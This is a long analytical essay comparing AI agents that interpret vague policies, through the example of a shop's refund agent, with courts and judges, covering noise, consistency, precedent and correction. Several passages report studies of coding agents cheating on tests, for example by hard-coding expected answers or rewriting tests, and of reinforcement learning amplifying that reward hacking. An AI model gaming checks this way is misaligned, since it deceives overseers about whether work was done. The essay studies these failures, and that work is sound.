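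*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave coding agents tests that contradict their instructions, so the agents could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on one set of tasks. If attempts were independent, a single extra one would have raised it to 55 percent, which suggests that an agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. The agents also received feedback on failed submissions, so some of the increase may come from the feedback rather than from the extra attempts themselves.

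Selection also affects which answers developers train on. Developers often sample many answers to a problem and keep one that a checker accepts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck accepted solutions to mathematics problems. The experts rejected 28 percent of the solutions found within two attempts, 35 percent of those that took three or four, and 49 percent of those that took five to eight. Harder problems explain much of this increase, because when correct answers are scarce, more of the answers a checker accepts are wrong. Sampling more answers per problem brings more of these hard problems into the training data.

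A scorer that picks the best of *n* answers has a similar weakness, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, and the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the scorer overrates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the true quality of the chosen answer has at most one turning point as *n* grows, so it can rise and then fall, or keep rising. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also distinguishes datasets on which picking the top-scoring answer backfires from those on which it doesn't.

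### When training rewards the selected reading

Rerunning an agent doesn't change its weights, but reinforcement learning changes them to make rewarded outputs more probable. If each round of training doubled the odds of the harmful reading, ten rounds would raise its probability from 3 to 97 percent. The agent would then usually follow that reading on its first attempt, even with no checker present.

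Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed a rise of this size in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but could also pass by rewriting the test. The team first trained them on about 15,600 passing solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which had passed by cheating. After this stage the models hardly ever cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate above 96 percent. Without the cheating examples, the same model didn't learn to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to cheat even with them, so selection doesn't always have this effect.

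A checker's mistake seems to matter more when it is the same across many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13 percent of the answers the checker accepted. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5 percent, because training on the other problems penalized that answer and all the problems shared the same weights. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 percent, which was too small a change to be a clear rise. With larger training steps, it rose by 60 percentage points.

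For the shop, this suggests that a checker may do little lasting harm if it wrongly approves one odd refusal, but could teach the agent a rule if it approves every refusal of a late parcel. However, the network had only about 100,000 weights, and the direction of the change depended on the size of the training steps.

The initial share of cheats among accepted answers can also matter. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness improved throughout training when that share started at 10 percent, but fell throughout when it started at 50 percent.

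OpenAI found a harmless example in ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures (*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI, 2026). That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI found creature words in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing models' outputs as training data helped reinforce the habit.

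### What inconsistent decisions can reveal

Variation can also help expose an unclear objective, an advantage these totals leave out. If two customers with identical complaints get different answers, they can compare them, and the shop may discover that "unfairly" needs a clearer definition. With a uniform misreading, every customer with a late parcel gets the same refusal, so there are no conflicting answers to compare and the records look consistent.

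The shop can look for conflicting readings by running each complaint twice. If each run has a 3 percent chance of the harmful reading, two independent runs disagree 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8 percent, of the time. Testing a hundred complaints this way has a more than 99 percent chance of revealing at least one disagreement. The same test would never expose a fixed misreading, and would almost never expose a reading that occurs once in a million runs.

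*EvilGenie* (2025) provides some evidence that cheating can point to ambiguous tasks. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on 22 to 44 percent of ambiguous problems, but on at most about 2 percent of unambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the higher rates represent two to four problems per agent. Still, a developer who looked at the problems where agents cheated most often would have found the ambiguous instructions.

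This benefit depends on someone keeping and comparing the decisions. If the shop's retry software discards the rejected attempts, it destroys the evidence, because the record then shows only refusals. A uniform mistake can also be easier to find when the rule is written down, as Robodebt's was.

An agent can also report an ambiguity without treating anyone inconsistently. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

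## How the comparison with courts changes

The original comparison is between one cautious court and one AI system. A real court system has hundreds of judges who decide separately and often disagree about similar cases. How far their mistakes spread depends on that disagreement and on what other people can do about it.

### Noise among judges

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein sort unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. Level noise is variation between judges in average severity. Stable pattern noise comes from judges' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, so two judges who are equally severe on average may still disagree about a young burglar or an elderly fraudster. Occasion noise is variation in how the same judge would decide the same case on different days.

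The three kinds add up as squares:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The main example is a 1981 survey in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. The standard deviation among judges looking at the same case was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise were each 2.4 years, and together they give 3.4 because their squares add (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). Each judge saw each case only once, so the pattern noise figure includes any occasion noise.

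Asylum decisions vary even more. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found a form of occasion noise in the same system, where judges who had just granted asylum were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse the next applicant, whatever the merits.

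A court system applies many readings at once rather than refining a single reading case by case, so a person's result depends partly on which judge gets the file. The United States tried to reduce this variation in sentencing with a broad rule, the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987.

Language models have counterparts to all three kinds of noise. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same responses, Claude flagged more of them than o3 did, which resembles level noise. The two models also flagged different things, which resembles pattern noise. Random sampling and irrelevant changes in context produce occasion noise.

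An organization that uses a single model has only occasion noise, because level and pattern noise are differences between deciders. Replacing 208 judges with 208 instances of one model would remove both without removing the errors behind them. Suppose the judges are right on average, but each one's severity is typically off by 2.4 years in either direction. If they share the defendants equally, the average error over all defendants is typically 2.4/√208, or about 0.17 years. If one of those judges, or a model that is equally far off, sentences everyone, the average error is typically 2.4 years. The expected squared error for a single defendant is the same in both systems, but with a single decider the error is a bias that affects every sentence, instead of noise that mostly averages out.

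### Two experiments with judges and models

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Those researchers had adapted it from an appeal at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military officer had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

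The case came in four versions. The tribunal's earlier decision supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or publicly mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for its context window, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

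| | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no reliable effect on them. GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but not detectably to sympathy. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means following legal rules without regard to other considerations. GPT-4o was only partly formalist, since it still upheld three quarters of the convictions when precedent favored overturning them. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so no one had to follow it. Posner and Saran also concede that remorse might bear on a defendant's state of mind, which would make sympathy more relevant than they assumed in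 their design.

Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model. A passenger hurt in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain and similar harms. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. A court in a third state had to decide which state's law applied.

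If the court was in Wyoming, a rule required it to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If it was in South Dakota, a standard required it to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. In the original experiment, 32 of the 61 federal judges (52 percent) gave the expected answer. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

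The gap is smaller than it first appears. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, while under South Dakota's standard only 22 of 48 did. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allows only one answer, because it lists the place of injury among the relevant factors and lets a court consider which state's law is better. Some of the 26 judges who gave a different answer may have been using that discretion. But 14 of the 26 counted where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit rather than at the time of the accident, which is a mistake however much discretion the standard allows.

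### When departing from a rule is a strength

Many judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31 percent applied it, compared with an expected 46 percent. The sample is too small to be sure that they disliked it, but that would fit with how state supreme courts have ruled. Fourteen have struck down similar caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Kansas cap in 2019, after the experiment.

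Posner and Saran draw on legal realism, the theory that judges depart from formal rules for moral, ideological and policy reasons. On this view, decisions that look like errors can help the law develop and keep public support, so a formalist machine that never made them would endanger the rule of law. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?" after noting that students apply the law rigidly.

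A departure from a rule helps the law develop only if other people can see it. In the Wyoming version, two judges avoided the cap by openly invoking a public policy exception. The losing side could challenge that exception on appeal, and a higher court could adopt or reject it. In the war crimes case, sympathy seems to have influenced the result, but no judge mentioned it in their written reasons, and a defendant can't appeal against an unstated reason. Realism therefore gives a better defence of open departures than of hidden ones.

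### Uniform answers and unstable ones

GPT-5's 200 matching decisions seem to conflict with the experiments in which labels, wording or the position of an instruction changed a model's answer. Posner and Saran themselves cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in a set of hypothetical disputes. Even at temperature zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions.

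The kind of case partly explains the result. GPT-5 received the findings of fact, a brief from each side and the full text of every authority they cited. These materials pointed fairly clearly to one answer, and models are usually most consistent when the reasons on one side are strong. The result also depends on the model, since Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score but six older models scored between 50 and 92 percent.

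In every run, GPT-4.1, which scored 50 percent, applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was always right under South Dakota's standard and always wrong under Wyoming's rule. This is the fixed misreading that the contrast with courts gives reason to worry about. Yet GPT-4.1 also changed 39 percent of its moral verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved its instructions. A model that applies a fixed reading in one task can therefore be unstable in another.

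Repeating a prompt also tests only one source of variation. Posner and Saran accept that their runs resemble asking one person again rather than polling a population. They tried one other set of instructions, which told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment, and the score stayed at 100 percent. Changing the instructions had more effect in the war crimes study. When they told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should consider sympathy too, the defendant's character still made no difference, but precedent no longer had an effect.

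A larger study also found that models decide consistently but depend on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. But the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) likewise found that models' answers to constitutional questions depend heavily on the prompt and on the counterarguments they receive.

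An agent can therefore answer consistently under one instruction and very differently under another. An operator who keeps the instruction fixed gets nearly a single reading, chosen by whoever wrote the instruction.

Even after 200 correct answers in a row, GPT-5 could still have an error rate of about 1.5 percent. The answers also all concern one accident, so they reveal little about how GPT-5 would handle a dispute with different facts.

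### How mistakes get corrected

Courts are less consistent than GPT-5 was on this accident, but they have ways of finding and correcting their mistakes. One is having different people decide cases. If judges in two regions interpret "unfairly" differently, lawyers notice the conflict and a higher court can settle it. Instances of one model are less likely to expose mistakes this way, because they share blind spots. Mixing models helps somewhat, although Kohli's nine model judges from seven developers were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

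Judges also publish reasons. An agent's log can be more complete than any court record, since it can contain every document the agent read and every token it wrote. But a log helps only the people who can read it, and the customer usually can't. Posner also warned in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its decision. The same was true of the judges who left sympathy out of their opinions. Unlike a court, the shop can run the case again with one fact changed and see whether the stated reason matters.

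Caputo quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah's point that a system of precedent makes judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. This reduces differences between judges, but it also spreads mistakes, so judges' errors aren't independent either. Later judges can limit the damage by reading the earlier reasons and explaining why they don't apply, and a higher court can overrule the earlier decision.

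A shop can imitate precedent by giving its agent a memory, which is software that saves past decisions and puts some of them into later contexts. How the agent will use them is hard to predict. Precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions by 22 percentage points in the war crimes case, but Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on the models they tested. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied an accepted cheat even after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Lower-court judges, by contrast, are expected to stop following a decision once a higher court has overruled it.

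An appeal changes the result for one person and can also change the law for everyone after. Human review of an agent often changes only the one result. If a reviewer overturns the refusal of a refund for one late parcel and nobody changes the agent's instructions, the next instance will refuse the next refund for the same reason. The tribunal's decisions against Robodebt likewise settled only individual cases. Review that happens only after a complaint also misses refunds paid by mistake, because the customers who receive them have no reason to complain.

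Finally, courts depend on parties who contest the facts and the law. In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the model had a brief from each side. A refund agent typically has a short complaint from a customer who doesn't know which facts matter. If the customer doesn't mention the employee's email about the 30 days, there is no lawyer to bring it up. An appeal is also supposed to be decided on its merits, but when an agent's decisions vary from run to run, customers can get a better result just by asking again. If each request has a 70 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, someone who asks twice has a 91 percent chance of a refund.

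### Why an agent doesn't learn from its last case

A judge who decides the dispute over the coat remembers it when a similar case arrives. An agent with fixed weights retains nothing from the dispute if the software discards its context when the run ends. If the agent had a 30 percent chance of misreading the employee's promise in the first case, it then has the same chance in an identical second case, even if a human reviewer corrected the agent in the first.

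The shop can change this by adding text to later contexts, through a memory or a new line in the instructions, or a developer can retrain the model. Added text affects only the instances that receive it, so the shop can include a note about written promises only when a customer mentions one. A new line in the general instructions reaches every instance at once.

Retraining reaches further, because every decision depends on the same weights. Suppose the developer trains the model on a single corrected case, in which the right decision in context *c*₁ was *a*₁. Training moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that most increases the log-probability of that decision. The log-probability of some other decision *a*₂, in another context *c*₂, then changes by approximately

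Δ log π(*a*₂ | *c*₂) ≈ η ∇log π(*a*₁ | *c*₁) · ∇log π(*a*₂ | *c*₂)

Here ∇ is the list of numbers showing how strongly each weight affects a log-probability, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Correcting one decision makes the other more likely if both depend on the same weights in the same way, and less likely if they depend on those weights in opposite ways. If they depend on different weights, correcting one has little effect on the other.

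A training correction resembles what Sunstein calls a wide ruling, because it can decide many cases that nobody has argued. It is harder to assess than a court's wide ruling, because the court states which cases its ruling covers. The reach of a training step depends on billions of weights, and a developer learns about it by testing. In the harmless case of OpenAI's goblins, a habit rewarded in one personality also appeared in responses that didn't use that personality.

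Developers can limit the spread by also training on cases whose outcome should stay the same, such as one where a customer invented the employee's promise. They can also test a new version before release and withdraw it if it does badly. These precautions limit the effect only for the kinds of cases someone has thought to include.

### Alignment as jurisprudence

Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment have the same structure. A judge facing a new dispute looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them, and a language model extends the patterns in its training data. When those patterns support several answers, developers try to make a model choose by values such as helpfulness or fairness, much as judges turn to justice or policy. On this account, models act like judges as well as assisting them, because they interpret language and choose between courses of action.

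Caputo pairs two methods of alignment with theories of law, matching Constitutional AI with Dworkin's theory and case-based reasoning with Sunstein's. Dworkin held that judges should decide by the principles that best justify the law as a whole. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes general principles and trains a model partly on AI judgments about which outputs follow them. Sunstein emphasizes reasoning by analogy between cases, which lets people agree on results without agreeing on a theory. In case-based reasoning, a model decides new cases by comparing them with old ones.

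The analogy is useful for comparing ways of writing objectives, but it is weaker as a description of deployed agents. A lawyer can name a precedent, distinguish it from the present case or ask a court to overrule it. Training examples influence a model jointly, and usually nobody can tell which of them produced a given refund. In Caputo's picture of judging, the reasons for a decision also guide later ones. A model with fixed weights produces reasons too, but they guide later decisions only if someone saves them and shows them to later instances.

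Proposals to align models with stored cases would supply that missing step. (Caputo discloses working with some of the researchers involved.) Feng and colleagues outlined one in *Case Repositories* (2023). Researchers collect questions that people might ask an AI system in some field and have experts identify the features that matter. A language model then writes variations on the questions, and members of the public judge what the system should do in each. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang tested a related method that shows a person or language model similar past cases along with a group's guidelines. Both people and models matched the group's own judgments more closely with the cases than with the guidelines alone. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes more broadly that developers draw on legal rules, principles and methods.

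For the shop, a stored case might record that a customer returned a coat on day 25, that an employee had promised 30 days in writing, and that the shop gave a refund because it must keep such promises. When another customer returns a lamp after a similar promise, the software would find the coat case and put it in the context. If the shop later decided it had been wrong about the coat, it could delete or amend that one entry, which is much closer to a narrow ruling than retraining is.

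Finding the similar case is the difficult step. Software that searches by topic might return other complaints about lamps, when the relevant similarity is the promise. Choosing which cases count as alike already requires some reading of "unfairly", so part of the interpretation happens during the search. The selection of cases also matters, as it did when Rhodes swapped one set of correct examples for another. If the agent's own decisions enter the library without review, the agent can repeat one mistake in many later cases.

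### The hope for objective judging

Some judges and scholars hope that consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words will make legal interpretation more objective by leaving less room for a judge's preferences. Pruss and Allen (2025) reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that preferences still play a part, because someone has to choose the model, the question and the facts to include, and the model's developers have already made training choices that no party to the case can examine.

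They grant that results would become more consistent if every judge put the same question to the same model. But the noise from judges' differing biases would then become a single bias shared by all of them. That bias would be harder to challenge if people took the consistent answer for a neutral one.

Pruss and Allen also deny that ordinary meaning is simply a fact to be measured. Textualist judges ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), US Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow the text disagreed about whether a ban on discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Part of the dispute was over whether attitudes in 1964, when Congress passed the law, were relevant context, and more data about how people use the word "sex" would not have settled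 that question.

Their last objection is about legitimacy. Even if a model predicted public opinion perfectly, a court that adopted its answer would be letting a simulated poll decide what the law requires. Voters elect legislators to make laws, but nobody has authorized courts to apply those laws according to the average opinion of internet users.

The first two objections also apply to the shop, since its owner has to choose what goes into the context and what fairness requires. The third matters less for a shop, which may set its own refund policy within the law. None of the objections shows that human judges do better. A judge's intuition is also opaque, and the asylum figures suggest that it can be far less consistent. The objections do show that an agent's consistency is no evidence that it has chosen the right reading. For example, GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent about the accident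 but wrong half the time.

### The contrast restated

Courts decide many cases through many judges, whose readings differ. A misreading stays local when the ruling is narrow or when someone can get it overturned, but a wide ruling from the highest court can spread it through the whole system. This is a better version of the first premise, which was that courts decide few cases and decide each one narrowly.

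How the other two premises fare depends on the agent:

| | Single reading | Noisy | Exercises judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one reading for every action? | Yes | No, it varies between runs | Yes, but relevant facts change the result |
| Where does a mistake recur? | In every case that turns on the point | In a share of cases, often with no common feature | Wherever the agent misjudges the same consideration |
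| What happens if a customer asks again? | Same answer | Perhaps a different answer | Same answer, unless the customer adds a relevant fact |
| Which cases must the shop reopen? | Those covered by the faulty rule | Possibly all of them | Those involving that consideration |

If an agent applies a single reading, the original argument holds, and one misreading of lateness affects all 30,000 customers whose claims depend on it. Judges who each decided for themselves would probably refuse some of those claims and grant others, unless a binding precedent contained the same mistake.

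Like the court system, a noisy agent can give different answers in similar cases. But each judge has a lasting leaning that others can trace to that judge, so a lawyer can compare one judge's record with another's. The noisy agent's errors arise in individual runs, so no single decider's record will show a pattern.

An agent that exercises judgment doesn't give every late parcel the same answer, so the cruder version of premise 2 doesn't apply to it. But it can still repeat a mistake. Suppose it weighs promises, delays and losses sensibly but gives too little weight to promises made by phone, and 4,000 of the million customers relied on one. It may wrongly refuse most of them, each time with a reasonable explanation that fits the file. A judge who made the same mistake would hear only some of those cases, and another judge might notice the error on appeal. The agent decides all 4,000, so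 the shop needs a reviewer who doesn't share its mistake and can change how it decides the next case.
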